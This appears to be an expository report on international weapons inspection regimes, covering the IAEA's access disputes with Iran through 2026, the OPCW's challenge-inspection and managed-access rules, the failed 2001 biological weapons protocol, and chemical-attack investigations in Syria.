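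The method faced a hard test in 2003 at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran said the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but had never held nuclear material. For months it refused to let inspectors take samples, and when it allowed them to in August, they saw that it had extensively renovated the building. The samples nevertheless contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium.

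Some of the particles were highly enriched, which at first looked like evidence that Iran had made nearly weapons-grade material. The IAEA later traced most of this contamination to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. Inspectors can use particles to prove that uranium was present in a room, but they cannot always tell who enriched it, and they can learn very little about how much there was.

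In January 2020 the IAEA requested complementary access, a right to enter at 24 hours' notice, to two other places where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran refused. The Board passed a resolution in June, and Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement on 26 August. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, recorded that by mid-September inspectors had taken samples at one of the places, about seven months after the request, and were due at the other later that month.

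Inspectors again found uranium particles at both places, one of which Iran had demolished years earlier. They had also found some at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, after satellite images showed Iran removing containers from it. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a structured, undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and used undeclared nuclear material in some of the work. The evidence had therefore survived the delays, but the delays did slow the response, and the finding came more than 20 years after the work it described.

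On 12 June 2025, before the bombing and the dispute over access to the bombed sites, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily, without ratifying it, until February 2021. Complementary access ended then, and the IAEA has since been unable to visit undeclared places in Iran or the workshops that make centrifuges.

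### Losing track of 440.9 kilograms

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The most serious concern was uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from weapons grade, which is roughly 90%. The IAEA put Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms when the attacks began, of which up to 265 kilograms would be uranium-235. The agency's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further.

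Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. The agency estimated the other eight from information Iran provided and the past operating records of Iran's plants. It could give a precise total because it had continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material was and what Iran had done with it. Inspectors maintain this record with regular measurements, cameras, and seals that reveal tampering. If a seal is intact, they do not have to weigh and analyse the contents again.

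The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. On 30 July 2025 it reminded Iran that a check was already overdue. In November, the agency reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material at the bombed sites.

Sending inspectors back would not automatically restore it. Iran would first have to report what had survived and where it was, and inspectors would then have to find and measure it. If they found less than 440.9 kilograms of uranium, the rest might be under rubble, or Iran might have moved it. Iraq created the same ambiguity in 1991 by destroying weapons without witnesses.

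Iran told the IAEA about its newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025 and agreed to an inspection. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. Eight months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it was working or whether it contained uranium.

### The doors Iran opened

Iran still allowed the agency some access. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August 2025. On 9 September Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, signed an agreement in Cairo with Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. The agency gave notice of 11 inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan over the next two days. At first Iran allowed only one of them, at the Tehran research reactor. It told the agency in November that any cooperation depended on a decision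 by its Supreme National Security Council.

On 20 November the Board requested regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. Inspections of undamaged sites still continued. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), completed on 27 February, inspectors had by then visited every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant that held no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities.

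This pattern kept the agency inspecting places where there was least to find, while the uranium closest to weapons grade went unchecked. Anyone judging by the number of inspections would have seen a working relationship.

Commercial satellite images supplied some of the missing information. In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The agency could use the images to decide where to inspect, but not to determine what the vehicles were carrying.

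Iran argued, with some justification, that normal inspections were impossible after the attacks and under the threat of more. Bombed nuclear plants are dangerous, and a government that expects more air strikes has reason to hide its remaining uranium whether or not it wants a bomb. The agency's confidentiality rules offer only partial reassurance, because they let it give specific information to the Board, where the United States has a seat.

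The safety argument is weaker for the required written reports on the damaged sites and the uranium in them, which Iran also withheld. For the new plant at Isfahan, the IAEA offered to examine the design information at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, so that nobody would need to enter a damaged building, but Iran did not take up the offer.

### War and referral in 2026

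The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of US-Iranian talks in Geneva that Grossi attended to advise on verification. Inspections stopped again. From then until early June, inspectors visited only Bushehr, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Iran had previously kept only the bombed sites closed, but now the agency also had no access to the undamaged research reactors and laboratories it had visited over the winter.

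The Board responded on 10 June with a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). It voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to declare it "essential and urgent" that Iran account for its uranium and let inspectors verify the figures. The Board had used the same wording about North Korea in 1993, and it had no effect in either case.

On 9 September, almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Britain, France, Germany and the United States sponsored the resolution. Farrey (2026) delivered their joint statement to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, which praised the agency's work as independent and impartial. Iran's mission in Vienna accused the agency of "politically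 influenced reporting", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Iran's complaint does not show that the agency's measurements were wrong, and Iran had supplied much of the data behind the figure of 440.9 kilograms. The Board is easier to accuse of acting politically, because it consists of governments and one of the resolution's sponsors had bombed the sites in question. Iran, Russia and China argued in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

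The Board had last reported Iran to the Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. A nuclear deal suspended these measures in 2015, and they returned in 2025. The Arms Control Association thought further action unlikely this time because Russia and China can veto it. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility". Further Council measures also seem unlikely to have changed Iran's mind, since it was already under attack and heavy sanctions.

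Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in late September that his country was willing to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The IAEA holds that safeguards are already a legal duty and that Iran cannot attach conditions to them, but in practice the agency has had to bargain. In its report of 13 November, it encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited Bushehr again in September but had been nowhere else.

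The same report described the agency as "increasingly concerned" about the new plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Earlier air strikes had destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, so an intact one at Isfahan would matter a great deal. The IAEA did not accuse Iran of diverting uranium to a weapon, but said it could not rule out diversion. Inspectors had seen neither the uranium nor the plant, so the evidence did not support a stronger conclusion.

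On 19 November the four sponsors of the September resolution again pressed Iran at the Board to let inspectors return, and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). By then, inspectors had been unable to check the highly enriched uranium for 17 months.

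## Surprise inspections and trade secrets in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The IAEA can ask to see an undeclared place, but it cannot enter without the government's agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can have inspectors sent to any site in another member's territory, and the accused government must let them in. Negotiators secured this right even though the treaty covers a large civilian industry full of trade secrets. Negotiators for the biological weapons treaty sought a weaker inspection right and failed to get it.

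### The organisation in The Hague

The OPCW carries out the chemical convention for its 193 members. An Executive Council of 41 governments supervises it, and a Technical Secretariat under a director-general employs the inspectors. Most inspections are routine. Inspectors watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, the last of which was eliminated in the United States in July 2023. They also visit civilian plants that handle chemicals on the convention's three lists, called schedules, that rank toxic chemicals and their ingredients by risk and by how widely civilians use them.

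However strong its suspicions, the Secretariat can open an investigation only if a member government requests one. The director-general reminded the Council at its last regular session of 2025 that the Secretariat cannot open one on its own initiative (OPCW, 2025).

OPCW inspectors can normally serve at most seven years. The members did not want a career bureaucracy, and turnover gives more countries a chance at the posts, but the organisation keeps losing experienced staff. *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (OPCW, 2025) describes continuing difficulty in keeping the right mix of specialists, which affects training and planning as well as inspections. In November 2024 the members let the director-general rehire former inspectors, and in March 2025 they extended this, as an exception, to other posts with a seven-year limit. The limit may also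 weaken neutrality a little, since an inspector who will soon need another job may seek one with a government or a chemical company. This problem was worse with UNSCOM's borrowed staff.

Late in 2026 the OPCW also lacked about a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Iran’s Araghchi Slams US for Undermining Global Chemical Weapons Watchdog* by the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News. By October the United States had reportedly paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, and an €8 million reserve was gone. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that some operations might stop in December.

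### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article IX gives the right to request one (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). Part X of the Verification Annex sets the timetable (same site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*).

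A government requesting an inspection writes to the Executive Council and the director-general at the same time. It names the country, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive, which reduces the risk of a leak. The director-general must acknowledge the request within an hour and begin preparing the inspection once the request is complete.

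The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, at least 31 of 41, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. This is a very strong form of the "red light" rule, because an accused government would need 31 other members to side with it within those 12 hours.

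The team is as small as the job allows and cannot include nationals of the accusing or accused country. The accusing country may send an observer. The accused country can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. The times below run from the team's arrival at the point of entry.

| Time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before landing | The director-general tells the accused government which site the inspectors will visit |
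| Hour 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| Hour 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Hour 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| Hour 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, where the team starts watching the exits |
| Hour 108 | The host has given the team access inside |
| 84 hours of inspection | The team leaves, unless the host agrees to an extension |

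Much of the delay comes from arguments over the perimeter. The accuser draws a line around the suspected site, at least ten metres outside any building. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of the original, so the host cannot use it to exclude a building. If the two sides have not agreed within 72 hours of the team reaching the site, the host's line becomes final. The 108 hours consist of these 72 and the 36 allowed for getting there.

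During the argument, the inspectors can work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may photograph and film the exits, keep traffic logs, and take surface wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water. They can inspect departing vehicles, although the host may shield sensitive cargo if it makes every reasonable effort to show that the cargo is unrelated to the accusation. Inspectors may not inspect people on foot or private passenger cars, so someone could carry out a vial or a memory stick.

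The host also has at least a day in which lorries can come and go unrecorded, because it learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands and need not start logging exits until 12 hours after. The rules allow up to five days between the warning and the team's entry to the site. That is enough time to remove drums and documents, but not necessarily every chemical residue from drains and soil.

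Hosts have much less time at declared industrial sites. They have to bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and can spend at most three more hours on the briefing and the inspection plan. The five-day delay applies to undeclared places, where a government would be more likely to hide a weapons programme. Governments accepted the delay because undeclared places also include military bases, weapons laboratories and company sites that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

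The team sends the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The accused government sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask for unrelated confidential details to be kept inside the Secretariat. The report describes the facts and how far the government cooperated. The Council then decides whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If it finds abuse, it can consider charging the accuser some of the cost.

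### What the host may cover

Under the rules for managed access, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the team can see inside the perimeter. The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment with sheets, log off computers and switch off displays. In exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to an area. Logging off the computers hides fairly little of the evidence a chemical inspector needs, but at an AI company the computers would hold most of it.

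Suppose inspectors visit a pesticide plant accused of making nerve agent, and the company's most valuable secret is a reactor design that gives it a better yield than its rivals. The company can cover the reactor's control panel and refuse to discuss temperatures or catalysts, but the inspectors can still take a sample from the waste pipe and test it for nerve agents, their ingredients and their breakdown products. The host may insist that the analysis report only whether these listed chemicals are present. The inspectors' instruments compare the sample with a library of known chemicals, and their software can withhold everything that does not match, which keeps the company's own product out of the results.

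The host can also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number or percentage of buildings or rooms. The inspectors choose which ones, so the host cannot know in advance where they will go. In a building with 40 rooms, inspectors who pick ten at random have a 25% chance of entering a single room used for illegal work. If four rooms are used for it, the chance that they enter at least one is about 70%. Random choice is therefore better at exposing a production line that fills several rooms than a cabinet hidden in one.

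The host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it keeps covered has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of a sheet, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The convention recognises a host's constitutional limits on searches and its right to protect national security, but the host may not use either to conceal a violation. Inspectors cannot force their way in. They can only report that the host refused access, and the Council must decide how to interpret the refusal.

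The yes-or-no chemical test can miss a banned weapon if it checks only for listed chemicals, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. Such a test could have missed the Novichok nerve agent that Russian operatives used in England in 2018, since the members did not add Novichok agents to the lists until the following year.

### How the chemical industry came to support inspections

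In 1984 the United States proposed a chemical weapons treaty with inspections "anywhere, anytime". Many observers assumed the Soviet Union would refuse. When the Soviets accepted the principle in 1987, American and British officials had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their most sensitive sites. Britain ran practice challenge inspections at military sites and developed much of what became managed access.

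Governments also ran trial inspections at civilian chemical plants from the late 1980s, with company staff as hosts. Companies had a general fear of espionage, and the trials helped them identify specific problems, such as which documents an inspector would need, which equipment to cover and how long a visit would interrupt production. An inspector usually had to establish that a plant was making what its owner had declared and was not making a listed chemical, which required much less detail than a competitor would need to copy the process. Industry representatives took these findings to the negotiators in Geneva and helped draft the rules on declarations and confidentiality.

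The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, then campaigned for the chemical treaty. Its members did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they had helped to write rules they could accept. They also wanted to protect their exports, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Biotechnology companies never had a comparable reason to support the biological treaty.

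Opponents in Washington were not persuaded. Three former defence secretaries testified against the treaty in 1997, arguing among other things that it would expose American companies to industrial espionage. The Senate approved it, but Congress wrote conditions into US law that weaken the treaty's inspection rights. The president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to admit inspectors. Samples collected in the United States cannot leave the country for analysis, so the OPCW cannot send them to its network of foreign laboratories.

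### Why nobody has requested one

According to the OPCW, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. Members had also never used the convention's separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack.

The threat of inspection may have stopped some governments from cheating, and a government that gave up a plan for fear of inspectors would be unlikely to announce it. But deterrence cannot explain the whole record, because violations did occur. Syria kept undeclared chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors were still identifying some of them in 2026. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead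 of bombing Syrian sites, and it considers at least one of those sites a questionable target.

Fear of retaliation is probably one reason governments with many secrets don't request inspections. The United States has accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. If the United States requested one, another government could respond by requesting an inspection of a defence laboratory in Maryland or Utah, which would go ahead unless 31 Council members voted against it. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for countries with few sensitive sites, which have not requested inspections either.

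An accuser also takes the risk that inspectors will find nothing. The accused government would have had up to five days to clean up, and the OPCW would then send every member a report with no evidence of a violation. The accuser would have revealed some of its intelligence and given its opponent something close to an acquittal. This risk is greatest when the intelligence is uncertain, which is also when an inspection would be most informative.

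Governments also have less confrontational options. Article IX encourages them to consult each other before requesting an inspection, and a government that receives a question must answer within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can pursue the matter and have the director-general set up a group of experts. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom to investigate the use or threatened use of chemical weapons. Many went at the request of the country where the incident happened.

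Governments have used these alternatives in the war in Ukraine. In November 2026 Britain told the convention's members that Russia was using riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield, which the convention forbids. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, relied on a Ukrainian national investigation whose methods the OPCW had endorsed. Russia denies the accusation and makes similar ones against Ukraine. According to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, Russia asked the OPCW in July 2025 for a technical mission under Article VIII, which is a request for assistance rather than a challenge. These routes are more useful for establishing what happened in a particular attack than for finding a secret factory in a country that does not want inspectors.

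Governments' fear that an inspection will find nothing and their access to gentler options explain the record on challenge inspections better than deterrence does. The two also reinforce each other, because each time governments choose a gentler option, requesting a challenge inspection looks more hostile, much as requesting a special inspection did at the IAEA after North Korea.

Disuse has also weakened preparations for challenge inspections. The OPCW trains for them, including with live chemical agents, and runs a situation centre around the clock, but many of its members have not provided the information that inspectors would need. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies that a team could use, and 20 had not given usable information on visas. Members should have finished this paperwork in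 the 1990s, and the gaps could delay a team that was ready to fly within hours.

### Laboratories that look alike

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits members from making or keeping germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. It allows research on vaccines and other defences, even with the most dangerous organisms. An inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory freezer therefore cannot call it a violation without knowing what the laboratory intends to do with it.

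Inspectors can seldom tell from a site's equipment whether it is making weapons. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on work by political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biotechnology with missiles in fixed silos. A silo is large and immobile and has one obvious purpose. A fermenter, the tank in which microbes grow, can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

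Quantity is also a poor guide. A chemical arsenal needs tons of agent, but a biological programme can keep a few vials and grow what it needs within days. Afterwards, workers can sterilise the tanks with steam, as vaccine makers do between batches. Staff interviews, production records, animal experiments and equipment for spreading germs through the air can still reveal a purpose that the tanks do not. Trade records helped UNSCOM in Iraq, but that work took years and more access than any government would willingly give.

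Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Brazil and Australia were among the governments that tested less intrusive methods in the 1990s, holding practice visits at vaccine plants, pharmaceutical companies or research laboratories. Visitors could generally check whether a site matched its declaration without learning how a company made its products. But the hosts were cooperative and had nothing to hide, so the visits could not show how well inspectors would do against a government that was cheating.

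The United States, Britain and Russia inspected some of each other's biological sites between 1991 and 1994, after a defector had revealed the Soviet weapons programme. At Soviet laboratories, British and American experts saw large production capacity and chambers for testing airborne germs, and did not believe their hosts' explanations. Russian visitors were suspicious of a Pfizer plant in Indiana, a former munitions factory that the US Army had converted during the Second World War to produce biological agents. The visits left each side more suspicious, and the arrangement collapsed. American drug companies concluded that voluntarily opening a plant to inspectors could lead to an accusation instead of clearing them.

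### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol, an additional treaty that would have created an inspectorate. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. Under this text, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine and production plants. Inspectors would have visited randomly selected sites from these declarations, after advance notice, to encourage accurate reporting. Members could also have requested investigations of suspicious outbreaks and suspected weapons sites. A new organisation, like a smaller OPCW, would have run the system.

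Drug and biotechnology companies objected most strongly to the random visits. A chemical company's secret is usually a process, but a biotechnology company's may be a microbe that it has spent years improving, and a few cells on a cotton swab could be enough to grow a copy. Companies often keep such strains and their growing conditions secret instead of patenting them, so a leak could destroy their value. The companies also feared that news of a visit would make investors or patients suspect a connection with germ warfare. Natural contamination was another concern, because some dangerous bacteria live in ordinary soil and a sensitive test might find them in an innocent factory.

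Supporters of the protocol replied that random visits would be few, involve no sampling and let the host control what visitors saw. Drug companies already let in government regulators, who examined their production records in far more detail than a treaty inspector would. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a national regulator is bound by national law and does not employ citizens of rival countries. The industry's main American association was more willing to accept investigations based on a specific suspicion, if strong safeguards applied.

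In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said amendments could not rescue it. The American delegation argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, and that the visits would put business secrets and biodefence work at risk. It also worried that other members would use the protocol to weaken export controls on sensitive equipment. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. Daley also attributes the failure to disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence and exports, but thinks they were harder to settle because peaceful biology is difficult to tell from weapons work.

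The American argument about detection was fairly strong. A government could have left a secret laboratory off its declaration, and random visits would have gone only to declared sites. Iraq had hidden its programme for four years from inspectors with far greater powers. But supporters expected declarations and visits to complicate cheating, because a government would need a consistent false account of its scientists, equipment and purchases. They had not promised that visits would find every hidden laboratory. Investigations would have given members an agreed way to follow up on intelligence, which they still lacked after the rejection.

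The United States government also had its own secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times reported on classified American biodefence projects, including a small germ production plant that a Pentagon agency had built from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government considered this legal defensive research, but inspectors might have struggled to tell it from a weapons project. That supports the American objection to visits, and it also suggests why other countries might have wanted them.

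### The negotiations in late 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. Its small support unit in Geneva collects voluntary annual reports, known as confidence-building measures. In 2025, 113 countries submitted reports, but 74 of them restricted access to theirs, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*.

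In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda for the first time in two decades. The group, which decides by consensus, failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and added a session in February 2026.

By the end of the August session, negotiators had provisionally agreed most of the report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) puts the share at 93.5% of the text, including passages settled only in informal talks, among them nearly all of the remaining sub-paragraphs on verification. The verification passages concerned what future discussions might cover, and nobody had agreed to admit inspectors. An earlier draft recommended another working group to hold those discussions. The provisional agreement lapses if the members cannot accept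 the report as a whole.

Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and their ministers agreed shortly before the August meeting to cooperate more closely on the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, while India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. Some of the hardest disputes had little to do with inspection. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), countries remained divided over how far they could restrict exports of biological materials and equipment, an issue that had also divided them in 2001.

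The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The group will report to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, noted that some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. He thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, was an obvious choice because it would cover investigations of alleged attacks.

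In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave few details. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that software could compare the annual reports with scientific publications, patents, budgets and equipment purchases, and flag inconsistencies for human analysts. Analysts might, for example, follow up on a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing in an active field. This would produce leads without anyone entering a building. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial.

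Such a system would have the most information on the countries that publish the most. Because about two-thirds of the annual reports are restricted, it could raise questions about open countries while missing secretive ones. Governments would also ask who controlled the software, and few would accept an unexplained accusation from a system run in Washington. Even a good lead would need a follow-up, and the convention offers only consultations, a complaint to the Security Council or, after an alleged attack, an investigation under the Secretary-General.

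The proposal had little visible effect on the August talks. In CBW Events' accounts of the first two days and the last day, the chairman mentioned AI as a source of new biological risks, and the American delegation spoke about legal wording, donors and laboratory guidelines. The accounts record no discussion of an American verification system.

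## Investigating chemical attacks in Syria

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, but OPCW inspectors have investigated chemical weapons in Syria since 2013. Much of their work concerned attacks during the civil war, when evidence could disappear within days. Inspectors reached the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus five days after a sarin attack in August 2013. They reached the nearby town of Douma two weeks after an attack in April 2018, and their investigation there is still disputed.

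### A roster with no right of entry

In early 2013 Syria did not belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW had no right to inspect there. The UN relied on an older arrangement, the Secretary-General's Mechanism. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate when a member state reports a possible chemical or biological attack, and the Security Council endorsed the request in 1988. The Secretary-General alone decides whether to investigate, so no government can veto an investigation.

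The Mechanism "is not a standing investigative body", according to *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Governments nominate experts and laboratories for a roster, and the Secretary-General calls on them for a mission. In July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified experts and 102 analytical laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026). UNMOVIC had a smaller roster but a Security Council mandate to enter Iraq.

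Experts sent under the Mechanism have no right of entry, so the Secretary-General has to negotiate each visit with whoever controls the territory. Syria asked for the 2013 investigation because it blamed rebels for an attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, set up a mission on 21 March, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström. Britain and France wanted it to look into other alleged attacks, but Syria objected. The team reached Damascus on 18 August, almost five months after Ban announced the mission.

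### Seven and a half hours in Ghouta

Three days later, rockets struck opposition-held parts of Ghouta before dawn and killed an estimated 1,400 people. Ban told the team to investigate this attack first. Syria agreed on 25 August, and the inspectors crossed the front line the next day.

The inspectors worked during daily five-hour ceasefires. According to the mission's report, which the United Nations (2013) released on 16 September, they spent two hours in Moadamiyah on 26 August and five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma on 28 and 29 August. A sniper fired on their convoy on the first day. They collected 30 environmental samples, measured and photographed rockets, and took statements from more than 50 survivors, medical workers and rescuers.

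The mission could work quickly because it had prepared carefully. Before each visit, it sent local doctors a checklist for choosing patients and had them set aside rooms for taking blood. The doctors presented 80 survivors, and the mission's medical experts chose 36 to examine and took blood from 34 of them. The OPCW and the World Health Organization had supplied the experts, so the mission did not have to train newcomers from the roster.

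Sarin breaks down quickly but leaves longer-lasting traces. In soil and water, it turns into isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which chemists treat as a distinctive marker of sarin. In the body, it binds to blood proteins, including the enzyme whose failure makes sarin lethal. Mohamed Salama, of the American University in Cairo, explains in Al Jazeera's *بعد 13 عاما.. "السارين" يفتح من جديد ملف جرائم نظام الأسد الكيميائية* that investigators can use these traces to prove exposure days after an attack.

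One laboratory found signs of sarin exposure in 29 of the 34 blood samples, and another found them in the same 29 and two more. Fourteen of 15 urine samples were also positive, but none of the three hair samples was. Most of the environmental samples contained sarin, its breakdown products or by-products of its manufacture. Twenty-six days after the attack, the mission reported "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets carrying sarin.

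The mission recorded that an opposition leader took charge of the team's security, local doctors proposed the patients, and people had moved rocket fragments before the inspectors arrived. Someone could have planted a rocket fragment in a courtyard, but faking sarin-bound proteins in the blood of about 30 people would have been very hard.

The same mission never reached Khan al-Asal. In its final report that December, it found the accounts of an attack there credible but could not verify them independently, because it had no munitions to examine and no samples with a chain of custody it could confirm.

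### What happens to a sample

A sample can support an accusation against a government only if inspectors can show that nobody has tampered with it. They do this with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the sample from collection to analysis.

In Ghouta, local medical staff drew blood while inspectors watched. At least one inspector kept hold of the samples until the team returned to its Damascus office, where inspectors documented, packed and sealed them. On 31 August, the inspectors handed the samples to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport, with Syrian representatives as witnesses. The two sides signed receipts only after checking that the seals were intact. The team also filmed and photographed the collection, sealing and handover.

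OPCW staff then broke the seals, split each sample into representative portions, resealed them and sent them to designated laboratories, which have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. If one laboratory makes a mistake, or someone there falsifies a result, another laboratory's result should expose it. The OPCW also has procedures for control samples and blanks, whose contents it already knows. These can show when a laboratory has reported sarin where there is none.

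None of this protects a sample before an inspector receives it. When inspectors cannot reach a site, they have to rely partly on samples from rescuers, local groups or governments. The OPCW (2017) reports that its investigators learned of an attack on 30 March 2017 at Ltamenah, a town in Hama province, only while examining an earlier allegation there, and that they could not visit the site. They also never reached Khan Shaykhun, where sarin killed dozens of people that April. The Syrian government supplied its own samples from Khan Shaykhun, and laboratories found sarin in those too, so the problem was less serious there than usual.

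### Two weeks to reach Douma

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, shortly after the Ghouta attack. Its membership gave the OPCW a legal basis for investigating chemical attacks there. By 7 April 2018, when more than 40 people died in an apparent gas attack on Douma, the OPCW also had a team with years of experience in Syria. The rebels were losing the town, and Syrian and Russian forces soon controlled it.

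The OPCW team arrived in Damascus on 14 April, the day the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response to the attack. Syrian and Russian officials told the inspectors that Douma was not yet safe. A UN security team scouted the sites on 18 April and came under fire. The inspectors entered the town on 21 April. Although the Syrian government and its ally Russia held Douma, getting into it took the inspectors longer than crossing an active front line had in 2013. Western governments suspected that the sites were cleaned up during the delay, but never proved it.

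The delay mattered more at Douma because the suspected agent was chlorine, which has many ordinary uses and reacts quickly with its surroundings. Unlike with sarin, doctors have no blood test that reliably detects chlorine exposure after two weeks. Residents had already buried the dead, so inspectors could not examine the bodies. Instead, they looked for unusual chlorine compounds in wood and other materials near two yellow gas cylinders, and compared the results with videos and witness accounts.

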